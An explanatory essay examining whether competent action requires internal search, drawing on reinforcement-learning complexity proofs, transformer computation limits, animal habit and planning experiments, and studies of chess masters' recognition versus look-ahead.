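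Looking ahead reduces the storage but takes more time. If the agent looks k steps ahead and then consults a stored value function, that function needs only 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces. With H at 20 and k at 10, that is 2,048 pieces instead of 2.1 million. But a simple ten-step look-ahead tries 1,024 action sequences, and 1,024 × 2,048 is again about 2.1 million.

This is a weaker argument for search than it looks, because the policy only reads one binary digit. A program can do that without look-ahead by doubling the number 20 times and checking the next digit. A simple program with a loop can therefore carry out a policy that is complicated for a shallow network. The proof shows that the system needs several steps of computation in a row, but not whether those steps have to be a search.

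The effect also appears in randomly generated tasks. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks whose world models had at most four pieces, and in 8.6% of them the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they designed the random tasks to fluctuate more, 68.7% had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces. On one such task, a standard model-free learner failed to get close to the best score even with 16,384 neurons and a million practice runs. Adding three steps of look-ahead at test time brought it close to that score.

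Look-ahead also helped at first in more realistic robot simulations. But Dong and colleagues found no realistic task whose value function was too complicated for a large enough network, and look-ahead added nothing once a model-free learner had practised long enough. In those simulations, look-ahead reduced the practice needed, which is an advantage on an unfamiliar task, but it wasn't necessary for good performance.

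The right action can be easy to represent even when the value function is hard to represent. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a task in which the agent sees a row of 0s and 1s, may flip any two digits at a time, and earns a reward when all of them are 0. Flipping two digits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so 1010 can reach the goal and 1011 cannot. The agent must know this parity to know the value of a row, and simple logic circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute it for long rows without growing exponentially. But the agent can play perfectly by flipping any two 1s it sees.

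Feng and Zhong constructed a second task with the same feature, in which the agent evaluates the gates of a logic circuit one at a time and gets a reward if the final output is 1. A good policy is to evaluate any gate whose inputs are ready, but predicting the reward requires computing the whole circuit. In both tasks the agent can act perfectly without being able to predict the outcome, which counts against the idea that good action always depends on such predictions.

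Feng and Zhong also trained networks of the same size to imitate the different parts of four simulated robot tasks. The networks made the largest errors on the value function, smaller ones on the policy, and the smallest on the world model and rewards. This fits the proofs, but the order can be reversed because, as Dong and colleagues point out, a world may contain any amount of complicated detail that has no effect on rewards. For example, a rat in a maze beside a river doesn't need a model of the currents.

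### Whether training prefers the shorter program

Training might produce search even where a system could do without it, if training favours compact solutions, as Wentworth expects. Wentworth took this idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper adds that a network that searches internally can discover details of its surroundings while it runs, so training doesn't have to put them all into the weights.

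Supporters explain the preference for simple solutions by counting settings of the weights. In a network with 1,000 weights that can each be 0 or 1, a solution that needs 100 particular weights to be right leaves the other 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings contain it. A solution that needs 200 appears in only 2⁸⁰⁰ settings. If training tried settings at random until one worked, it would be 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely to find the simpler solution. Real training follows a path through the settings instead of sampling them at random, so this is a rough picture at best.

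A search program is far shorter than a table of stored answers. Ten lines of code take up perhaps a few thousand bits, while the table for the five-by-five maze takes up more than 10¹⁵. But compact rules can be as short as a search program, or shorter. The instructions for following a wall are shorter than the search program, so a preference for short programs would favour the wall follower if the number of steps didn't matter. The rule for Nim is about as short as a program that searches the game, and it runs much faster.

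Search does better when one procedure serves many tasks. Suppose a separate rule takes r bits for each task, while a shared search takes S bits once plus m bits per task for the goal and whatever the world model needs. For N tasks, search is shorter when

S + Nm < Nr

In a hypothetical case where r is 500 bits, S is 10,000 and m is 300, search becomes the shorter choice after 50 tasks. If m is larger than r, search never becomes shorter, so the argument depends on keeping m below r. Tasks in the same world can share most of one world model, which keeps m small and favors search. Tasks with little in common each need their own model. Some supporters therefore expect search only in networks that train on a great variety of tasks.

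The argument also depends on what counts as short inside a network. A program needs only one copy of a loop's instructions to run them 25 times. A single forward pass has no loops, so a network that labels the maze one step at a time needs a separate copy of the instructions in each layer, and training has to learn every copy. Even a compact solution can be hard to learn. Dong and colleagues tried a related design, with repeated look-ahead built into the network's structure, and found it hard to train even on a toy task, although it could in principle represent the value function.

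Long addition gives another reason for doubt. The school method is short, and explanations of it are common in language models' training text. Yet when researchers gave leading models long sums to do without tools, the models made many mistakes, and they got some longer sums right more often than shorter ones. A system that had learned the school method would not behave like that, so these models seem to have learned a collection of partial methods.

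Nobody has directly shown that a search with a simple goal is simpler for a network to learn than a bundle of heuristics that does equally well. This matters most for the strong version of the claim, which compactness supports to some extent if the tasks are varied and share a world. Like matrix inversion, wall following in a maze can be given any goal without being a search, since the walker just stops when it reaches the right cell.

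### How much fits into one forward pass

A search also takes time, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers in which to run it. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied transformers whose internal numbers have limited precision, with a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. They proved that a fixed-depth circuit can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass. Each gate in the circuit counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. The class of problems that these circuits can solve is called TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) places transformers in the same class even with far higher precision than practical computers use.

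Transformers process all the words of a text at the same time, which makes them quick to train but limits what they can compute in one pass. A longer text adds parallel work but no more sequential steps. If some widely believed conjectures hold, one pass can't exactly solve every case of several standard problems, including systems of linear equations, logical formulas like those in 3-SAT, and planning. Even determining whether a route connects two cells of a maze is at least as hard as anything such a transformer can compute in one pass.

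These results describe what happens as problems grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a real transformer might easily solve small cases, and that these can still be quite large. Suppose a network has worked out which pairs of cells lie within four steps of each other. It can combine those routes to find the pairs within eight steps, then sixteen, and ten such doublings take it from single steps to routes of 1,024. The network needs to be wide enough to keep track of all the pairs, but it doesn't need a layer for every step of the route. So the theorem still allows a modest search inside a single pass.

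Written reasoning removes the fixed limit. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. In the maze, for example, such a model can write down the cells next to the goal, read them back, write down the cells next to those, and continue. Each pass does a small part of the computation, and the text stores the results. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 words, with one pass for each, can run up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

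For the middle version, this means that a search too long for one pass must continue in written reasoning, in an outside program or through actions in the world. A network that solved problems requiring such long computations in one pass, whatever their size, would contradict the theorem or one of the conjectures. But some long computations aren't searches. A model that adds twenty long numbers column by column needs many steps in a row, yet it never compares possible actions. Long written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model is searching, and a reader has to look at what the steps do.

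Writing out extra steps doesn't make every search practical. A model that tested every setting of a formula with 50 true-or-false variables might need more than 10¹⁵ attempts. To finish, it would have to rule out most settings without trying them, which would take good heuristics, either learned in training or worked out from the formula itself.

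## Planning and habit in animal and human brains

Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether animals choose by predicting outcomes or by repeating what worked before. Edward Thorndike held that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and that the animal learns nothing about what the response leads to. Edward Tolman held that rats learn what each action leads to and use this to choose. The two theories predict different behaviour (Drummond and Niv, 2024). If Tolman is right, a rat that presses a lever for food should press less once it stops wanting the food, or once pressing stops producing it. If Thorndike is right, the rat should keep pressing as before in both cases until new experience weakens the link.

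### Learning a maze without a reward

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every time and slowly stopped going into dead ends. A second group never found food and improved much less. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. On the twelfth day these rats made about as few errors as the rats that had found food all along. They had learned the layout during the first ten days, but didn't show it until they had a reason to reach the end. Psychologists call this latent learning.

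The simplest way of learning stored values can't produce such a jump. It passes credit for the food back one step per run, so a single meal raises the value of only the last of the 14 turns. Crediting the whole rewarded run at once doesn't help much, because it also credits the wrong turns in that run.

But the jump doesn't require the rat to imagine future moves either. While wandering, it could build a successor representation, a learned map of expected future visits, and one meal would then be enough to give every square a value. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) uses such maps to explain why latent learning depends on how an animal moved while exploring. A record of only which squares connect would not depend on the animal's movements, as long as it had covered the whole maze.

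### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation is a cleaner test because it needs only one action and one reward. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the original experiment, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then injected some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, when they ate the pellets. Other rats got the pellets and injections at separate times. The first group came to eat fewer pellets. When both groups could press the lever again, with no pellets delivered, the rats that associated the pellets with illness pressed less.

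The dispenser had to be empty during the test because the rats could otherwise have learned from the pellets that pressing now led to a bad result. Pressing had never produced a bad pellet, so a stored link from lever to pressing should have been equally strong in both groups. To press less, a rat had to combine two facts it had learned separately, by predicting one step ahead that pressing would produce pellets and then evaluating those pellets as bad.

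Adams reported in 1982 that the effect depends on practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the reward was devalued pressed less for it afterward, but rats that had earned 500 did not. The heavily trained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, which is how psychologists usually define a habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) adds that such rats ignore devaluation only while no pellets arrive. Receiving the pellets can therefore correct a habit when the rat's knowledge of them does not.

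Even lightly trained rats do not evaluate outcomes as a planning program would. In earlier work by Balleine and Dickinson, rats that had been ill once after drinking sucrose solution kept pressing a lever for it until they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. In the 2005 study, 16 thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order to get sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Rats made ill with lithium chloride straight after the session cut back on the second action the next day, but not the first. A planner with a complete model would have cut back on both, since the first action is useful only because it allows the second to produce sucrose. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again after the illness performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues conclude that separate processes control the two actions, so when animals cut back on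 the action closest to the reward, it is not always evidence of planning.

Brain damage affects habits and goal-directed actions differently. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of a rat's brain, makes rats insensitive to devaluation even after moderate training. Damage to the nearby infralimbic cortex prevents the usual habits from forming. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) treats these results as strong evidence for two systems. However, *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that a rat with prelimbic damage might fail the devaluation test because it cannot recall or use what it knows about the outcome, not because it has formed a habit.

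### Five attempts to give people a habit

Researchers have had surprising trouble producing habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to repeat Adams's result with tasks from earlier habit research.

In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that it was safe. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other wrist's signal, and the group with more practice adapted about as well as the group with less. A version with unpleasant noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal gave similar results. In a third task, with coins that suddenly lost their value, participants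 made no more mistakes after 160 repetitions than after 32.

The last two experiments copied the one study that had succeeded, a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues with 31 people. At New York University, 64 hungry volunteers pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips, then ate one of the two until they wanted no more. Those who trained for one day averaged 1,897 presses, and those who trained for three days averaged 8,642. Both groups then pressed less for the food they were tired of, and the data were about four times as likely if the extra training made no difference as if it did. A parallel experiment in Amsterdam also failed to reproduce the 2009 result.

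These results don't show that people were planning. De Wit and colleagues point out that participants in the shock experiment could have followed a new rule, to ignore one side of the screen, without predicting the result of each response. Three days of practice is also very little compared with years of repeating a habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the training into a phone game, and longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. Unexpectedly, the people who used the app most were more likely to stay goal-directed.

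Recent work suggests the tests are partly at fault. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that the other classic test, in which responding now prevents the reward instead of earning it, also failed to detect habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, describe the opposite error, in which the experimenter mistakes a sensible choice for a habit. This can happen when the devaluation is too weak, because a participant may keep responding for a reward that is still worth having.

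### Why practice might turn plans into habits

The most influential explanation of the rat results comes from Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. Their model gives the brain two controllers that estimate the value Q of each action a in each situation s. The model-free controller, which they place in the dorsolateral striatum, deep in the brain, keeps a stored value and corrects it by the rule that the trial-and-error rat used in the maze. After each experience it moves the value by a fraction, called the learning rate, of the prediction error δ:

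δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This rule already accounted well for much of the activity of dopamine neurons, but Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) argue in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* that it gives an incomplete picture of how the brain controls action.

The model-based controller, which they place in the prefrontal cortex, works values out by tree search when it needs them:

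Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′), summed over the possible next situations s′

R is the expected immediate reward and P is the probability of each next situation. The controller applies the same formula to the actions at s′, and so on down the tree. If a rat learns that pellets make it ill, R falls at the end of the tree, so the next search gives pressing the lever a low value.

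Each controller also estimates how uncertain its values are, and the one with less uncertainty determines the action. Suppose that after 20 presses the stored value has a typical error of 0.3 and the search has one of 0.1. The search controls behavior at this stage because it makes better use of limited experience. After 500 presses, the error in the stored value might have shrunk to 0.05. The search still has to approximate in a large tree, so its error stays near 0.1 and the habit controls behavior instead. If the reward is then devalued by pairing it with illness in another setting, the rat keeps pressing, because the illness changes neither the stored value nor its estimated uncertainty. The model also implies that actions close to the reward should stay goal-directed for longer, since searching a shorter tree introduces less error.

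This arrangement makes search most useful when a task is new, though not in every new task, because a controller that has learned nothing about a situation has no tree to search.

### A choice with a rare surprise

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed what is now known as the two-step task to separate the two controllers in people. A participant first chooses between two symbols, here called left and right. Left leads to a pink pair of symbols 70% of the time and a blue pair 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. The participant then picks one symbol from the pair and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly, so participants always have a reason to keep learning.

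Suppose someone chooses left, lands on the blue pair by a rare transition, and wins. A simple model-free learner credits the first choice. If both first choices started with a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, left rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, so the learner picks left again. A model-based learner credits the blue symbol instead, which rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while the pink ones stay at 0.5. It then works out the first choices from the transitions:

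left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

So it switches to right, the choice that usually leads to blue. If the person had lost instead, the predictions would be the other way round. The two learners disagree only after rare transitions:

| Previous round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | repeat | repeat |
| Common transition, loss | switch | switch |
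| Rare transition, win | repeat | switch |
| Rare transition, loss | switch | repeat |

People did some of both. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but more so after common transitions than after rare ones. Later studies have found the same mixture. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), a study that included people with alcohol use disorder, the average participant scored 0.63 on a scale from 0 for purely model-free to 1 for purely model-based.

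The brain scans were harder to reconcile with two separate controllers. Daw and colleagues expected activity in the ventral striatum to follow only model-free prediction errors, but it reflected both model-based and model-free predictions, in about the proportions that best explained each person's choices. The balance between model-based and model-free choice can still shift. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) found that people relied more on model-free choice when their right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was disrupted. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found that people also learn to adjust the balance to what their surroundings demand.

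People in the original task had little reason to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) simulated both kinds of learner and found that planning barely increased the winnings, partly because the odds at the second step never differ much. A low planning score may therefore mean only that planning wasn't worth the effort. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments* (2025), for example, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did worse than healthy people on a task that required deeper planning, but neither group showed any planning on a two-step task.

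### Habits that look like plans, and plans that look like habits

A high planning score is not reliable evidence of planning either. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that a learner can produce the model-based pattern without a world model if it treats where it last won a reward as part of its current situation. With enough practice, it can store two rules, "after a win at pink, choose left" and "after a win at blue, choose right". By following these rules, the learner switches correctly after a rare win without predicting where either choice will lead.

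The rules work only if left always leads mostly to pink. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021), Akam and other researchers built a task in which the transitions occasionally reverse, so that left starts leading mostly to blue. A learner with fixed rules then goes to the wrong place, while one that has updated its world model still chooses correctly. The study found activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, that predicted the coming state. This makes planning a more convincing explanation in this task than in versions with fixed transitions.

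The opposite mistake, counting planning as habit, may be common in people. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave participants more detailed instructions, including a story that made sense of the transitions. Participants' choices were then mainly model-based, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. The mixture of the two found earlier could have come from people who were planning with a wrong idea of the task. For example, someone who believed the left symbol was unlucky would blame it for a loss even after a rare transition, and an analysis that assumed participants understood the task correctly would count this as habit. Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022) also found that explicit knowledge of how the task works strongly increases model-based choice.

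A few sentences of explanation can change how people choose before they have practiced. A system that learned only from its own rewards could not use such an explanation. A failure to plan in an unfamiliar task may therefore come from a poor world model rather than an inability to search.

### Between the two controllers

The successor representation passes the devaluation test for the same reason that it coped with moved food in the maze, and it has trouble with changed links, as it did with the barrier. If T holds the probabilities of moving from each state to the next under the animal's usual behaviour, and r lists the reward in each state, then *Reward Bases* (2024) derives the values V as

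V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the present state. T is built into the stored matrix M, but r is not.

Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people for this weakness in 2017, using a design described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024). For example, participants first learn that picture A leads to B and then C, which pays $10, while X leads to Y and then Z, which pays $1. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with one change. In one condition, the payments are swapped, so B still leads to C, but C now pays $1 and Z pays $10. In the other, the links are swapped, so B now leads to Z and Y leads to C. In both conditions, X becomes the better start, although participants have not seen A or X again.

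With γ at 0.9, the entry in M for reaching C from A is 0.9², or 0.81, so A is initially worth $8.10. If C drops to $1, A drops to $0.81 at once. If the link changes instead, the learner corrects the row of M for B, but the row for A still has 0.81 for C, so A keeps its value of $8.10. A full tree search would pass both tests, while a model-free learner would fail both because it has had no new experience of A or X.

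People changed their preference in both conditions, but less reliably when the links had changed. This fits a mixture of cached predictions and model-based computation better than it fits either alone. It is hard to explain the failures with changed links if people always search a complete and accurate tree, or the successes if they have only a stored M. Russek and colleagues showed that a learner can update M for the changed links by replaying remembered steps while resting before the next choice, which moves the computation to the time between choices.

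### Paths in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, which animals need for memory and navigation, might hold such a map, look ahead, or do both. Many of its neurons are place cells, each active when the animal is in a particular spot. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) proposes that these cells represent each place partly by where the animal is likely to go from there, as the successor representation does.

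Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, found activity that seems more like look-ahead. Rats in an open arena, two metres square with 36 food wells, alternated between searching for food at a random well and returning to a fixed home well. Before a rat set off, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path through the arena. These paths tended to run from the rat's location to the remembered goal and predicted where it went next, even when it had never made that trip before.

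This was strong evidence that the brain can represent a new route before the animal takes it. But the rats did not need these sequences to get home. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) repeated the task with 28 rats and used the drug muscimol to silence the hippocampus. The rats still ran efficiently from random wells to the home well. In an open arena, a rat that knows where home lies relative to landmarks can simply head towards it, so the task may not have required planning.

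Other evidence concerns places the animal has never visited. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (2015), rats could see food in a corridor but could not enter it. While they rested, their place cells fired in orders that matched their later runs there. The reviewers noted that about as many sequences ran backwards as forwards, which is not what one would expect if the rats were imagining the trip to the food. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports at least two uses of replay in people. Before a choice, the brain replayed possible future paths more when planning was more beneficial. After the result was known, it more often replayed paths the person had visited less in the recent past, which probably helps preserve the memory of them.

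In 2017 Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody adapted the two-step task, which rewards planning, for rats. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* (2021), inactivating either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, reduced model-based choice. This is causal evidence, whereas recordings and scans show only that activity accompanies planning. The rats showed almost no model-free learning, perhaps because they had trained much more than human participants do. This fits poorly with the idea that practice turns plans into habits. But long training also lets rats learn the sophisticated habits that Akam and colleagues described, so the result is less decisive than it would be if the task's transitions reversed.

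Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an artificial network that shows how habit and look-ahead could work together. At each point in a maze, the network can either move or simulate a sequence of moves, called a rollout, which takes time it could have spent moving. It draws the simulated moves from its own policy, so the candidates come from learned habits. The result feeds back into the network and can change its next move. After training, the network plans mainly when planning is worth the time. This accounts for variation in how long people think before they move, and the rollouts resemble replay recorded in rats. The network is evidence that such a system can work and can reproduce the data, though real brains might do it differently.

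### Changes that a habit cannot follow

A habit can adjust to a change that the animal has practised, as long as something in the present situation indicates which case applies. It can also adjust to a change that the animal encounters by acting, although this may take many attempts. It can't adjust to a change that the animal learns about separately from the action, such as illness after eating a pellet somewhere else, or a blocked passage discovered several steps beyond the choice. Learning about a change this way leaves the action's stored value the same.

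Rats and people often choose correctly on their first attempt after learning that a reward or a link between states has changed, so they must be combining the news with older knowledge, either when they choose or while they rest beforehand. A stored map and a quick evaluation are enough to handle a changed reward. A changed link requires more, and success after such a change is better evidence of prediction at the time of choice if replay has had no chance to update the map. Experimenters can test artificial networks the same way, by changing a goal or a rule without letting the network practise.

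This evidence supports the middle version of the claim for a particular kind of change, but the tasks are very small. A lever press requires predicting one step ahead, and the two-step task has only four possible final choices. Hard problems have far larger search trees, which neither a rat nor a person could search without some way of ignoring nearly all the branches.

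## Recognition and look-ahead in chess masters

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so three moves by each side can play out in about 1.8 billion ways. Nobody can examine them all in the few minutes a tournament allows per move, yet masters often find a good move in seconds. In 1909 the Cuban player José Raúl Capablanca walked around a ring of 28 amateurs, spent two or three seconds at each board, and won every game. According to Scientific American (2006), he supposedly said, "I see only one move ahead, but it is always the correct one."

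If strong players choose moves this way, chess is a counterexample to the middle version of the claim, because they solve hard problems without searching at the time.

### Finding the good moves early

In 1938 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began asking chess players, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, to think aloud while they chose a move. From the transcripts, De Groot (1978) found in *Thought and Choice in Chess* that masters and weaker players looked about equally far ahead and considered about the same number of moves. The difference, as Chase and Simon (1973) summarise it in *Perception in Chess*, was that masters spent their time on good moves while weaker players worked out the consequences of bad ones. De Groot judged that Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, a comparison Gobet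 repeats in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*.

De Groot's masters did search, although people often cite this result as evidence that masters don't need to. If strong and weak players look equally far ahead, the depth of their search can't explain why one is stronger, but both may still need to search.

Later findings on search depth also conflict. Campitelli and Gobet gave players more complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper, faster and through more positions. When researchers repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players in 2011, grandmasters and international masters again searched faster than weaker players. But *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, a Chess.com article, describes work by Pertti Saariluoma in which grandmasters searched fewer positions than masters, and less deeply. A player who already sees that a position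 is winning has no reason to look further, so depth probably depends on the position as much as on the player.

### Five seconds with the board

Chase and Simon tested what masters see so quickly by showing positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each and asking them to rebuild the positions on an empty board. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the other two, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Later experiments found that strong players keep an advantage on random boards, but a much smaller one than on real positions.

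Chase and Simon explained this with the idea of a chunk, a familiar group of pieces that a player remembers as one item. Short-term memory holds only a few chunks, but a master's chunks contain more pieces than a beginner's. They identified the boundaries between chunks by timing the players. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example because one defended the other, while pieces separated by a longer pause were related about as often as chance would predict. In middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to a few common types, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with its defenders.

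One prediction was that all three players would recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 per position and the beginner 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might group chunks into larger structures, or fill gaps by knowing where pieces usually stand.

The experiment tested how well players remember where the pieces are, which is different from knowing what move to make. Chase and Simon's theory connects the two by supposing that a familiar pattern brings a likely move to mind. The player imagines making the move and recognises patterns in the resulting position, which bring a likely reply to mind. Gobet stresses that recognition therefore happens at every step of the search. In SEARCH, a computer model that Gobet built on this theory, a version with 150,000 chunks represents a grandmaster. Of the moves this version considers, 85% come from stored patterns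 and 15% from general heuristics.

On this account, chess masters use recognition to find candidate moves and to do much of the evaluation, which makes look-ahead possible for a human. If recognition cuts 35 moves to three at each turn, a player looking six half-moves ahead has to examine 729 lines of play instead of 1.8 billion.

Players can also judge a whole position by recognition. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) briefly showed positions to 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class grandmasters, and asked which side stood better. Stronger players judged more accurately. Skill, the position's complexity and how evenly balanced it was together accounted for 44% of the variation in the size of the errors. So strong players' stored knowledge includes something like a value function, which reduces how far ahead they need to look.

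### Playing chess while adding numbers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that experts normally don't search at all. They describe five stages of skill in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*. A novice follows simple rules, such as making any exchange that wins points, and loses to an opponent who sacrifices a piece for an attack. A competent player makes plans. An expert has met so many positions that the right move comes to mind. *Expertise and Intuition* compares this theory with Simon's, in which intuition is the recognition of stored patterns. The theories differ over what happens in the expert's head, but in both, practice replaces slow reasoning with something fast.

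To demonstrate their view, the brothers had the international master Julio Kaplan play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that the play was still fluid and coordinated.

The time limit ruled out long analysis, and the sums kept Kaplan from silently talking through variations. But the brothers tested only one player and report no matching series without the sums, so nobody can tell how much the adding weakened his play. The opponent had just as little time, and one master can beat another even when both play much worse than usual. Five seconds is also enough to check a reply or two.

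Adding numbers may also leave a player able to look ahead. In *Working memory in chess*, Trevor Robbins and colleagues (1996) gave players tactical positions to solve while doing a second task. Repeating words aloud had no measurable effect, but pressing keys in a pattern, which occupies spatial memory, made their moves worse. Producing random letters, which demands constant attention, made them worse still. Strong players were affected as much as weak ones. People seem to picture chess variations as they follow them, so Kaplan may have been able to look ahead to some extent while adding. His demonstration makes it very likely that masters can play at their level without long deliberation, but it doesn't show that they can do so without any look-ahead.

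### Taking the time away

In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon found a larger test in matches that world champion Garry Kasparov had played against four to eight members of a national team at once. Kasparov had as much time for all the boards as each opponent had for one, so he had between an eighth and a quarter of the usual time per move. With four later matches included, his median result was that of a player rated 2682, compared with his normal rating of around 2750. A player rated 2750 can expect to score about 60% against one rated 2682, so the loss was small, and Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition matters more than search. But the estimate is rough, because the middle half of the results covered a range of about 204 rating points, three times the size of the loss.

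Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) counted blunders instead. They compared games among top grandmasters at normal speed, with about three minutes per move, to games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where the same players had less than 30 seconds per move. In some of the Monaco games, the players could not see the board. A chess program marked a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move.

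| Type of game | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|
| Normal | 5.02 |
| Rapid | 6.85 |
| Rapid, blindfold | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst considered the 36.5% rise in blunders substantial and took it as evidence that looking ahead is important. Gobet replied that the rise is modest when players have less than a sixth of the time, and that it should have been much larger if search were the key to their skill. For a player making 40 moves a game, the increase comes to one extra blunder in about 14 games. Gobet also pointed out that a blunder count misses the small mistakes that decide most games between grandmasters.

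Gobet's inference is weaker than it seems, because search gives diminishing returns. If a player considers three moves at each turn, examining six times as many positions adds only about 1.6 half-moves of depth. A player given one sixth of the usual thinking time should therefore lose less than two half-moves of depth, even if they rely entirely on search, so a small decline in quality of play fits both theories.

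Blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, cuts the time further. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, reasoned that if fast processes account for most of chess skill, the best players at normal speed should also be the best at blitz. In three sets of tournaments, blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in normal ratings, a correlation of about 0.9. This is good evidence that fast and slow chess draw on much the same skill, but it doesn't show how much players lose by playing fast, since the correlation would be just as high if every player became 300 points weaker at blitz. It also cannot separate recognition from the ability to search quickly. Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues (2007) found that ratings predicted the winner less well as time became shorter, both in online games and in world championship matches.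 They concluded that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) measured more directly how much thinking helps. They recorded the move players first preferred in each tactical problem and the move they chose after deliberating, then scored both with a chess program. On average, the later move was better for both experts and weaker players, on both easy and hard problems. *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012), an eSchool News article, presents this as evidence against trusting intuition. However, every problem had a clear best move that calculation could find, so the experiment doesn't show how much thinking helps in quiet positions. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022) compared tactical positions with strategic ones, where a move's benefits appear much later, and found that weaker players' choices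 suffered more in the tactical positions, especially under time pressure.

Experts' first moves are therefore good, but search over consequences still improves on them.

### Estimating how far someone looks ahead

Think-aloud transcripts record only what a player manages to put into words. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, instead estimated planning depth from players' moves. They used a variant of tic-tac-toe in which the first player to get four in a row on a four-by-nine board wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue, but it lacks the large body of theory that chess players study.

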